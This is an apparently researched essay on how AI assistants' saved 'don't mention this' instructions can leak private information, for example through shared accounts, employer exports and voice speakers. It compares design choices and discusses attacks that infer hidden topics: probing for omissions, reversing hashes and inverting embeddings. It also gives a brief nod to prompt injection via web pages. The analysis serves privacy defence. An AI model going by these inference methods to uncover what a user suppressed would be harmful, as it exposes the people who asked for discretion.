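All these limits depend on Sean having his own account that his mother can't enter. In a Pew survey that Levy and Schneier cite, half of parents knew the password to their teenager's email, which often lets a parent reset other passwords, and 48% had looked through phone records and messages. Many Saudi parents in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* used the same ChatGPT account as their children, partly to monitor them. The study attributes this to parental controls being absent or unfamiliar. A parent who shares an account can see everything that OpenAI's linked accounts withhold.

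Children can also discover what a parent wanted hidden. On a shared account, a child using ChatGPT for homework can ask what it remembers and read about a parent's miscarriage. A separate account may not prevent this if the child can open the parent's phone. Levy and Schneier mention press reports of children who unlocked their parents' iPhones with their own faces.

### Voice assistants in a shared room

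Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home run on speakers that a whole household uses. Both companies let people register their voices so that the device can match a request to a person. The device only estimates who is speaking, and it can be wrong when a command is short, the speaker has a cold or two sisters sound alike.

If an assistant mistakes one person's voice for another's, the error could do more damage with a never-mention instruction than with most requests. Suppose Joanne tells a kitchen speaker, "Don't mention my miscarriage," and it mistakes her for her sister. If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each person, it would store the instruction in the sister's memory. Joanne's own memory would have no such rule, so the assistant could still bring up the miscarriage with her. Her sister could also see the instruction on her own memory page, and she would probably work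 out that it was Joanne's.

If the speaker mistook Joanne's sister for Joanne, it could answer the sister's questions using what it had stored about Joanne. The risks Chen and colleagues list for assistants designed for one user include exposing stored data to other people in the household and treating someone else's speech as the main user's. Many of the studies they reviewed anticipate such problems rather than measure them, so the review doesn't give a rate for them.

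Even a low error rate would add up. If a household makes 20 requests a day and its smart speaker attributes 1% of them to the wrong person (both figures are invented), that comes to 73 mistakes a year. Nearly all would concern timers and the weather, but a wrongly attributed instruction stays in the wrong user's saved memory until somebody finds it.

Perfect recognition wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone in the room hears the answer. Levy and Schneier retell a well-known story about the American retailer Target, which worked out from a young woman's data that she was pregnant and posted her a leaflet of baby offers. Her father saw it before she had told him about the pregnancy. A speaker that correctly recognises Joanne and asks how she has been feeling since March would likewise reveal private information to anyone else in the room.

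The person who installs the speaker usually also controls it. In a study that Levy and Schneier cite, people who set up smart-home devices often hadn't consulted the others in the house because "they did not consider them equal decision-makers in the home." If Paul had set up the speaker in the kitchen, Maria might not have known which voices it recognised or who could read its history.

### How an employer can export what it can't view

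Anthropic's help page says that the administrators of a workplace Claude account, called owners, "can't view or edit a user’s individual memories." It also says that administrators can export conversation history, and that the standard exports include memory entries.

The two statements are compatible if the promise refers only to Claude's own screens. An owner has no page in Claude for reading or changing Joanne's memory, but can download an export and read it outside Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference this way, though it is hard to see how else both statements could be true. Joanne should therefore assume that her employer can read anything in her work memory by exporting it.

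The defaults give Joanne some protection. Memory is off by default on the Team and Enterprise plans. Sensitive topics have a separate control, also off by default, and even after an owner allows them, Claude saves nothing sensitive until Joanne herself opts in. Unless the filter makes a mistake, her miscarriage should not be in her work account's memory. But exports also contain her chats. If she had the March conversation on her work account, her employer could find it there, whether or not a suppression record exists.

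The memory entry matters most after Joanne deletes that chat, because the entry stays and a later export could still contain one line about March. She can delete that line too. Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their memories, so the deletion wouldn't appear in an audit log, whereas Paul might see such a deletion on a tablet. However, someone who compared an export from April with one from June would see what she had removed.

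On a work account, an employer could read an incognito chat that the employee can no longer find. Joanne might well choose incognito for a question about bleeding, since Claude keeps these chats out of her history and her memory. But Anthropic retains them for at least 30 days for safety purposes, and owners can export them during that time.

In a large company, the owner is probably someone in IT who has never met Joanne and exports data only for an audit or a legal dispute. In a kayak business with ten employees, it could be the manager who sets her hours. If the firm is in the EU, that manager would need one of the exceptions in Article 9 to look for her health data, but would still be able to open the file without one. The manager might also find the line by accident while searching the export for a supplier's invoice.

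People who share their screens at work may have a particular reason to make never-mention requests. Joanne, for example, wouldn't want Claude to bring up her miscarriage while colleagues are watching her screen in a meeting. But if she types "don't mention my miscarriage" on her work account, she gives her employer a copy of that information. She would do better to keep the subject off that account altogether, so that Claude has nothing to bring up there.

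## Search delistings and blocked names: suppression lists that outsiders reconstructed

Somebody has to open a settings page or a file to learn about Joanne's miscarriage from her phone or a data export. People can also work out what a system is suppressing by noticing what is missing from its output. Outsiders have done this with Google Search and ChatGPT without breaking into either.

### Google's delistings and the BBC's list

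In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove outdated or irrelevant results from searches for their name. The page stays online, and Google still lists it for other searches. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, which would disappear from searches for "john smith" but still come up for "trip to paris". To keep the page out of searches for the name, Google needs a lasting record that links the two, much as an assistant needs a note of what Joanne doesn't want to hear.

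At first Google told website owners which of their pages it had delisted, but not who had asked. One of the first pages delisted was a blog post by the BBC's economics editor, Robert Peston, about Merrill Lynch's losses. A search for the name of the obvious suspect, the bank's former boss Stan O'Neal, still found the post, according to an update to Salon's *Google purges negative press coverage of former Wall Street CEO* (2014). Peston concluded that the request had almost certainly come from someone who had commented on it.

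Later that year the BBC announced that it would publish a list of its delisted pages, 46 at the time. Its head of editorial policy, David Jordan, spoke of the public's "right to remember" and thought Google had wrongly hidden some articles. One article, about a trial of alleged Real IRA members, no longer came up in searches for any defendant's name, although the court later convicted two of them.

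When the list appeared in June 2015, Neil McIntosh, a BBC managing editor, described it as a contribution to the debate about the ruling. He also objected that delisting made parts of the BBC's archive harder to find. He warned that readers "should not leap to conclusions" about who had made a request, HuffPost UK reported. The list didn't name the requesters, but it linked to the articles, and nearly all of them named somebody.

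### How researchers worked out who had asked

Anyone can repeat the test behind Peston's discovery about O'Neal. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, applied it to 283 delisted articles that British news organisations had made public, 167 of them from the BBC. The articles contained an average of 2.1 names, so each had only a few candidates. The researchers searched Google's UK site for each name together with the article's title. They ruled a person out if the article came up, and concluded that the person had requested the delisting if it didn't.

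The researchers identified 80 people, who accounted for 103 of the articles (36%). They repeated the searches on google.com, which then still showed results delisted in Europe. The article came up every time, so a badly worded search could not explain why it was missing from the UK site. They could not identify who had requested the other 180 delistings, probably because the requester wasn't named in the article. Searching for the names of commenters identified nobody else. Most of the 80 were ordinary people, and the researchers kept their names secret.

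A second experiment used no published list. The researchers collected 85,123 article addresses from the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, using search terms such as "fraude". They narrowed these down to 4,164 articles, which gave 6,410 pairs of an article and a name, and searched for each pair. Two articles appeared in searches for their titles but disappeared when the researchers added a particular name. Nobody had previously reported either article as delisted.

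That is one discovery for every 3,205 searches, which is slow for a person but easy for a program that can get around Google's limits on automated searches. Xue and colleagues conjecture that a determined attacker could find 30–40% of the delisted news articles in the EU. They base this estimate on their success rate with the British articles, so it is much less certain than their discovery of two delisted articles.

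Being identifiable didn't usually bring more attention. Xue and colleagues found tweets mentioning 44 of the 80 people. In the two months after the news organisations republished the links, 20 of the 44 were mentioned more often and 24 less often. The news organisations had published only links, and the researchers think a list of names could have had a much stronger effect.

Google had already tried to avoid singling out people who request delistings. In Europe, it shows a notice that results may have been modified, which it says appears for most names, including those of people who never requested a delisting. An unnamed source told Search Engine Land that this was meant to protect individuals. It keeps the notice from identifying who made a request, but the researchers' test looks for the missing article instead.

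Google has since stopped supplying the information behind lists like the BBC's. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) fined Google 75 million kronor (about €7 million) over its handling of delisting requests. It also ordered the company to stop notifying site owners, because they could undo a delisting by republishing the page at a new address. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reports that the notices no longer identify the pages. The change would not have prevented the El Mundo experiment, which didn't use notices.

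Xue and colleagues could see only one effective defence, which was to hide a delisted article from every search, including searches without the person's name. Many people would consider that censorship. Even then, someone who knew the article existed could become suspicious if it never came up.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't produce

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever a conversation included the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this happened even when they asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who directs the Berkman Klein Center, found that ChatGPT also failed when his name was the answer to a question (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

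Once people knew what the error looked like, they tried other names, and within days they had found six. 404 Media also tested whether the names were blocked because of The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited work by Zittrain and another blocked professor, Jonathan Turley. It entered the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and got no errors, which made that explanation unlikely.

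Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly could get the same names without an error, so the block was evidently in the software around the models. Anyone with both kinds of access could ask the same question with and without the block, much as Xue and colleagues had compared two versions of Google.

OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. A spokesman added that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but he wouldn't discuss individual cases. OpenAI soon unblocked the name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused errors.

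Some of the six had complained about ChatGPT, as Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* and the other reports describe.

| Blocked name | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery; settled out of court |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him; filed no lawsuit |
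| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None; says he didn't ask OpenAI to exclude him |
| David Faber, television news anchor | None known |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | None known; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Techdirt infers that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to a deletion request, and considers much of the writing about the reasons speculative. Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. OpenAI hasn't confirmed a reason for any of the five names that remained blocked.

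The error messages exposed entries on the list but not the reasons for them, so people guessed. Many users of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories decided that the name "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Others suggested a theatre historian who had been mistaken for a Chechen militant using the same name as an alias. If OpenAI's account is correct, there may have been no request from any David Mayer.

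### What an assistant's silence could reveal

In both cases, people noticed a gap in otherwise normal output, then varied their questions until they knew what caused it. An assistant that follows Joanne's instruction too broadly could give her away the same way. Suppose she shares her screen with a colleague while they plan a coworker's baby shower. She asks the assistant for party games, and it suggests a film quiz and a wine tasting. Her colleague asks it to include something about the baby, and it offers a quiz about travel. The colleague has never seen Joanne's memory settings but might well wonder why the assistant keeps avoiding the subject.

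The risk depends on how the assistant interprets Joanne's request. If it avoids mentioning only her miscarriage and otherwise discusses pregnancy normally, the colleague will see nothing odd, because nobody expects an assistant to bring up a miscarriage while planning a party. Avoiding the whole subject protects Joanne from more reminders, but makes it easier for others to notice the omission when pregnancy would normally come up.

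Mark could investigate deliberately. Suppose he has Joanne's phone, but her settings don't display the request. He can ask questions whose usual answers mention pregnancy, such as who should avoid soft cheese or saunas, then compare the answers with those from a temporary chat that doesn't use her saved memories.

A single reply would tell him little, because a model's answers vary. Say the assistant normally leaves pregnancy out of 40% of its answers to such questions, and out of 95% if it has been told to avoid the subject. Each answer that doesn't mention pregnancy then multiplies the odds that there is an instruction by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. After *n* such answers in a row,

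odds = starting odds × (0.95/0.40)ⁿ.

If Mark initially puts the chance of an instruction at 1%, one such answer raises it to about 2%, five to 43% and ten to 98%. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes the answers are independent. But something else in Joanne's memory, such as a preference for short replies, could shorten all ten answers and mislead him. Comparing them with a temporary chat wouldn't rule this out, because that chat would lack the preference too. He would also need to ask about something unrelated and see whether those answers were shorter as well.

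The pattern becomes clearer the more reliably the assistant obeys. If it obeyed only occasionally, Mark would have a harder time detecting the instruction, but Joanne would keep hearing about pregnancy.

Mark could then find out which other topics the assistant avoids by asking about fertility treatment, adoption and names for a friend's baby. But he still wouldn't know why it avoids them. He might conclude that Joanne is secretly pregnant, has had an abortion or doesn't want children with him. Like the theories about David Mayer, his guess could be completely wrong, and it could damage their relationship as much as the truth would.

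This application to personal assistants is an inference from the two cases. The closest experiment is Holtzman and West's test with secret words, but its task, choosing between two stories, is much easier than working out from an ordinary conversation that Joanne has had a miscarriage.

### Who could run the test

Anyone with an internet connection could test Google's delistings, and anyone using the ChatGPT app could test a name. Users could also share their results, which gave thousands of others something to try. Joanne's record is much safer than a list that applies to everyone, because her instruction affects only her own assistant. Strangers who ask ChatGPT about soft cheese from other accounts learn nothing about her, however many of them try.

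Xue and colleagues needed thousands of searches to find two unknown delistings because they did not know whose requests they were looking for. People close to her, such as Mark, have an easier task because they know whose assistant they are questioning and may already have a suspicion about the subject.

Still, most people with access to her account don't need this indirect test, since they can read her chats or ask the assistant what it remembers. The test matters more to people who can't see the record or who have only the assistant's replies to go on. A colleague watching her screen or a guest listening to her kitchen speaker would usually see or hear too few replies to be sure of anything, unless one omission was especially obvious.

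A forbidden name can produce an obvious omission in a single reply. Maria told ChatGPT never to bring up Paul's name. If it treated this as a ban on the word "Paul", it would have trouble saying who wrote songs with John Lennon, just as the block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name. Suppose Paul asked about Lennon's co-writer on the tablet Maria left behind. If ChatGPT answered "another member of the Beatles", he could suspect, without opening her memory settings, that she had banned his name.

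## Ways to obey the instruction while storing less

An assistant can avoid mentioning Joanne's miscarriage without storing a sentence that says she had one. It only needs enough information to recognise the subject. An operator could store that information in a vaguer form, for a shorter time, or where fewer people can read it.

Any way of storing less has to account for the same four readers: a thief who obtains the operator's data, a court or opposing party, somebody using Joanne's account, and Joanne herself. If the March chat is still in her account, all four can read about the miscarriage there, however carefully the operator stores her request, so this section compares only ways of storing the request. Researchers have tested how well coded text hides its contents, but the judgements here about wording, expiry dates and masking are inferences from how such notes work.

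### Saying less in the note

If Joanne's note said "Avoid pregnancy topics", a thief, her employer's lawyer or Mark would have to guess the reason. Joanne would still come across a reminder in her settings, but a milder one.

A vague note hides Joanne's reason only if people with other reasons have the same note. Suppose that 30 of every 100 users with the note "Avoid pregnancy topics" had a miscarriage (an invented figure). A blackmailer who assumed that Joanne was one of them would have a 70% chance of being wrong. But a model that words each note freely might write "Avoid pregnancy topics, especially loss and bleeding" for her, which reveals the reason. An operator could prevent this by offering a fixed list of subjects, such as "pregnancy and babies". It could also leave the date off the note so that a lawyer couldn't match it to a chat.

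The assistant could follow the vaguer note quite well, but it would also avoid the coworker's baby shower, and other people might notice.

Maria benefits more from leaving out the reason. "Don't bring up Paul" would work as well as her longer note, and her husband wouldn't learn from it that she calls what he did abuse.

An operator could go further by storing no individual notes and relying on a general rule against raising painful subjects unprompted, like the one in the posted copy of Claude's instructions. That rule reveals nothing about Joanne, but it wouldn't help Maria, because nothing in Paul's name marks it as a painful subject.

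A general rule would also frustrate people who want an assistant to remember their disability. They could make exceptions, such as "you can mention my wheelchair". The assistant would have to store those exceptions too, but they would record things the users are comfortable having it mention.

### Keeping no note, or keeping one for a while

The operator could also erase every mention of the miscarriage and keep no record of Joanne's request. Once the last logs and backups had expired, a thief, a court or Mark would find no record of either, and Joanne could correct the note about lentils without being reminded of the miscarriage. The assistant might still work out what had happened from remaining records, such as her January question about prenatal vitamins, or bring up miscarriage in general.

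Instead of storing any note, the operator could delete everything about Paul, including his favourite meals, which might suit Maria better. The assistant would then have no reason to suggest those meals, and nobody would need to store his name. But the protection would end as soon as she mentioned him in another chat, and Paul might notice that old chats were gone. Deletion also doesn't suit anyone with a duty to preserve evidence.

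A note with an expiry date is as readable as any other until that date, and the assistant can follow it just as well. The note is then deleted, and the assistant can no longer follow it. If a thief copies the operator's database once, at a random moment in the next five years, the copy has a 10% chance (6 months out of 60) of containing a note that lasts six months. Expiry does not remove copies already made, including Joanne's own exports.

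The expiry date needs some thought, because a six-month note from March would expire in September, around when Joanne's baby would have been due. If the March chat were still in her account, the assistant could start mentioning the miscarriage just when she would least want to hear about it. The operator could avoid this by deleting the fact and the instruction on the same day. It could also ask her whether to renew the note, and "One of your hidden topics expires next week" would be a kinder way to raise it than "Do you still want us not to mention your miscarriage?", which is the kind of reminder she wanted to avoid.

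### Masking the entry

A masked entry appears in the settings as "1 hidden topic" until the user unlocks it, perhaps with a PIN. The assistant can obey the instruction as well as it did before, because the operator still stores the full sentence and the model still receives it.

If Joanne had several hidden topics, she would need a way to tell them apart. She could choose her own label for each, such as "blue", whereas "Added on 14 March" would defeat the purpose.

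Mark would still learn from the line that she had hidden something. An operator could make it less informative by showing a "Hidden topics" line in every account, even when nothing is hidden, much as Google shows its notice for most names.

The mask also has to cover more than one page. If Mark can still ask "What do you remember about me?", the model may repeat the entry. The software would have to keep the entry out of the model's context for such questions, and out of data exports, until someone entered the PIN.

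### Hashing the words

Websites can check a password without keeping a readable copy of it, by storing a hash. A hash is a fixed-length code that a formula computes from text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to run the formula backwards. In an example from the US Federal Trade Commission, the phone number 123-456-7890 becomes a 32-character string beginning 2813448c.

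An operator could apply this to Joanne's request by storing the code for "miscarriage" and deleting the word. Before showing her a reply, the software would compute the code of every word in it and hold the reply back if any of them matched the stored code.

A thief could defeat hashing by guessing. Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, explained the method in a 2012 post on the agency's blog, *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* There are only a billion possible US Social Security numbers, so an analyst can hash them all and see which one produces the stored code. Felten estimated that a laptop could do this in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and it now takes seconds.

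There are far fewer subjects that people might ask an assistant to avoid. A list of 100,000 phrases would probably include most of them, and a computer that makes a billion guesses a second would get through the list in

100,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0001 seconds,

or a ten-thousandth of a second. Full names take longer, but not by enough to matter. Combining 10,000 first names with 100,000 surnames gives a billion possibilities, so the computer would find "Stan Hale" within a second.

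Operators can add a different piece of random text, called a salt, to each user's phrase before hashing it. Two users who avoid the same subject then have different codes, and a thief can't prepare one list that works for everyone. But as Dan Kaminsky pointed out in a comment on Felten's post, a salt is normally stored next to its code, so the thief can steal both and guess again for each user. Making the 100,000 guesses for each of a million users would take 100 seconds.

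Felten agreed, and said the hash needs a secret key that the operator protects. A thief without the key can't test guesses. However, Joanne then has to trust whoever holds it. If the operator holds it, an intruder who gets both the key and the codes can test guesses, and a court could order the operator to check whether her code matches "miscarriage". If only her phone holds the key, the phone has to check replies because the operator's servers can't.

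In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous. It cited its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had allegedly sent Facebook hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. The FTC says Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target them with advertisements. EU law would also treat Joanne's code as personal data for an operator that can connect it to her account.

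Even a well-protected code wouldn't reliably stop the assistant from mentioning the subject. A small change in the text gives a completely different code, so a filter that stored only the code for "miscarriage" would miss "miscarriages", "pregnancy loss" and "when you lost the baby". The model also can't read the code as an instruction, so the code wouldn't help it avoid the subject when writing a reply.

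The filter would suit Maria better because a name has few variants, though it would also block Paul McCartney. Mark or Paul could test it by typing questions until a reply failed, as ChatGPT's users did with "David Mayer". Joanne would see only a meaningless code in her settings. That would spare her the reminder, but she couldn't check that the entry was correct.

### Storing the meaning as numbers

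Embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of OpenAI's embedding models, text-embedding-3-small, produces 1,536 numbers for each text. Software can measure how close two lists **a** and **b** are with their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning.

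The operator could store the embedding of "the user's miscarriage" instead of the words. Its software would then leave out any old chat or saved memory whose embedding was too similar, so that the model never saw it, and would check finished replies in the same way. In an invented example, "when you lost the baby" scores 0.7 for similarity to the stored embedding, "baby shower games" 0.5 and "quick pasta dishes" 0.1. A limit of 0.6 blocks only the first, while lowering it to 0.4 also blocks the baby shower, which brings back the problem of noticeable omissions. The question about nursery paint might get through at either limit, since it isn't close in meaning to a miscarriage.

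Software can often turn a text's embedding, such as a list of 1,536 numbers, back into the text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to correct the guess, using the difference between the guess's embedding and the original one. After repeated corrections, their best version recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. (A token is a word or part of one.) They concluded that embeddings need the same protection as the text itself.

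The method also works on newer commercial models, though the results aren't directly comparable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. They ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when judging whether a recovery was exact.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered exactly | General prompts recovered exactly |
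|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were prompts that people might type to an assistant, not medical records. Many may have been easy to recover because they followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". The study did not measure how much of a text the models could have guessed without the embedding. Still, "The user had a miscarriage and does not want it mentioned" is only slightly shorter than the tested length, and a standard note would also follow a common pattern.

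The test requires exact recovery, but a thief doesn't need it. Recovering the note as "User had a miscarriage, doesn't want to talk about it" would count as a failure but would still expose Joanne. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often failed attempts revealed the sensitive part, though an automatic comparison rated the recovered prose as close in meaning to the originals.

Training the attack for OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five powerful graphics cards. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked examples of texts with their embeddings. It uses a language model to generate sentences, then scores how well each fits the stolen list.

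There are so few likely subjects that a thief might not need any of these methods. They could compute embeddings for the same 100,000 phrases and pick the one closest to the stored one. If "pregnancy" scores higher than "divorce", the thief knows to try phrases related to pregnancy next, whereas a wrong guess about a hash provides no clue. Anyone who can query the embedding model can do this, and OpenAI and Mistral both sell access to theirs.

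Operators can add random noise to the numbers, but this also makes paraphrases harder to recognise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack built to remove the noise first. An operator could also keep its embedding model private. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, all the attacks it reviews need either access to the model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This would help, but the protection would again depend on a secret, and a court could order the operator to use the model to test a guess.

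### Keeping the note on the user's device

If the note exists only on Joanne's phone, a thief who breaks into the operator's database won't find it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that when data exist only on users' devices, an attacker has no central place to steal everyone's at once, and researchers can inspect the devices. A court would have to get the note from Joanne or her phone rather than from the company. Mark could still read it on her unlocked phone, and she could still come across it herself.

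The assistant could obey the instruction if the model also ran on the phone, but phones can't run the largest models. If the model ran in the cloud, the phone would have to either send the note with each question, which exposes it again, or check the replies itself. A small model on the phone could replace "How have you been since the miscarriage?" with a neutral greeting before Joanne saw it. The operator would never receive the note, although it would still have whatever she typed in her chats.

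A note that stays on one device has no effect on the others. The assistant on Joanne's laptop could still mention the miscarriage even if the one on her phone didn't, and if she lost the phone, she would lose the instruction. Keeping the note on one device would help Maria, though. If she made her request on a new phone that didn't synchronise with anything else, Paul wouldn't find it on the tablet, as long as the chat in which she made it stayed on the phone too.

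### A key that only the user holds

The operator could instead encrypt the note and leave the key with Joanne. A thief who stole the operator's copy, or a court that ordered the operator to hand it over, would get unreadable data. The court could still order Joanne to produce a readable copy. If her unlocked phone applied the key automatically, Mark could read the note there without knowing about the key, and Paul could do the same on Maria's tablet. If Joanne lost the key, the note would become unreadable and the reminders could start again.

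During a conversation, however, the model still needs a readable copy, as it does with encryption at rest. Apple confirms that this applies to the hardware behind large cloud models. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. Anthropic, in a paper on running models confidentially, judged it not yet mature enough for the size and speed that AI models require. *AI Assistants*, an analysis of AI in encrypted messaging, also describes such methods as far from practical.

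While the model is using the note, Joanne therefore has to rely on the computer that runs it.

### Private processing

Some services now decrypt messages only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a server designed so that even the server's owner can't look inside. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how a chat of this kind works:

1. The user's device and the sealed environment agree on a temporary key.
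2. The environment proves that it is genuine hardware running in its protected mode.
3. The device encrypts the message and sends it.
4. The environment decrypts the message, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply.

*Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* describes a prototype from the same group in which the protection added only about 1% to the delay for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

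Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, to delete it after replying, and to give nobody access in the meantime, including its own staff. The servers have no general-purpose logging, so they couldn't build up the kind of log that DeepSeek left open. The equipment that directs traffic to the servers has no key to the requests, so an attacker who copies them on their way in, as Dragos thinks somebody did at one AI provider, shouldn't be able to read them.

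Apple also makes it hard to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple's equipment selects a small group of servers for each request without knowing who sent it, and only those servers can read the request. A thief who took over one server could read a small share of all requests but couldn't single out Joanne's.

Apple publishes a record of the software on these servers so that outsiders can check its promises, and its devices send data only to servers running software in that record. Researchers can download the software and examine it, but may have to wait up to 90 days after it enters the record. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres and that the full set of protections there would arrive gradually over the summer.

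These servers keep no data after each reply, so they can't store a never-mention instruction. Joanne's phone could store the instruction and send it with every question. That would combine a cloud model with on-device storage and leave no lasting copy with the company. Apple doesn't describe such a feature.

Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, takes a similar approach. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Confer encrypts conversations with a key generated and stored on the user's device. Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He also says that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", though he thinks the big companies could build them. He has a competing product to promote, but OpenAI's handover of 20 million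 conversations supports his criticism.

Meta offers an incognito mode for its assistant in WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the mode runs on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware designed to keep out even Meta's own administrators. Meta has also promised an option that would prevent the company from seeing data in Muse, its newer assistant. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) reported in September that this option was not yet available and that Muse's default setting let Meta train its models on what people typed.

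Private processing can still fail if the software around the hardware has mistakes. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding several flaws that broke the privacy of Meta's system. The audit took place before launch, and Meta fixed all the flaws. The firm warns that secure hardware isn't a "silver bullet". In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also question whether servers with this hardware solve the problem, and consider AI that runs entirely on the device less worrying.

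Private processing also doesn't change what the assistant does with the note after reading it. The model could still mention Joanne's miscarriage in a letter to her employer, or reveal it to an attacker who had hidden instructions in a web page.

### The designs compared

Operators can combine these designs. If Joanne only wants the assistant to stop bringing up her own miscarriage, erasing the record of it and relying on a general rule would probably work best. If she wants to avoid the whole subject, a vague entry from a fixed list, masked and stored on her phone, would reveal much less than the sentence about March. The table shows what each design reveals by itself, assuming the March chat is gone.

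| Design | Thief with the operator's data | Court or opposing party | Someone on her account | Joanne in her settings | How well the assistant can obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | A hint | A hint | A hint | A milder reminder | Well, but it avoids harmless subjects too |
| General rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Only for subjects it recognises as painful |
| Erasure, no record | Nothing, once backups expire | Nothing, once backups expire | Perhaps a gap | Nothing | Well for her own miscarriage, not for the subject in general |
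| Expiry date | Full note until then | Full note until then | Full note until then | Full note until then | Well until then |
| Masked entry | Full note | Full note | That she hid something | A neutral label | Well |
| Hash with a secret key | Nothing without the key | Whether a guess is right, if the operator has the key | Whether a word is blocked | A meaningless code | Poorly, because it misses paraphrases |
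| Embedding | Probably the subject | Probably the subject | Whether a subject is blocked | Meaningless numbers | Fairly well, depending on the limit |
| Stored on her device | Nothing | Full note, from her | Full note, on that device | Full note | Well, on that device |
| User-held key and private processing | Nothing, if the protection works | Full note, from her | Full note | Full note | Well |
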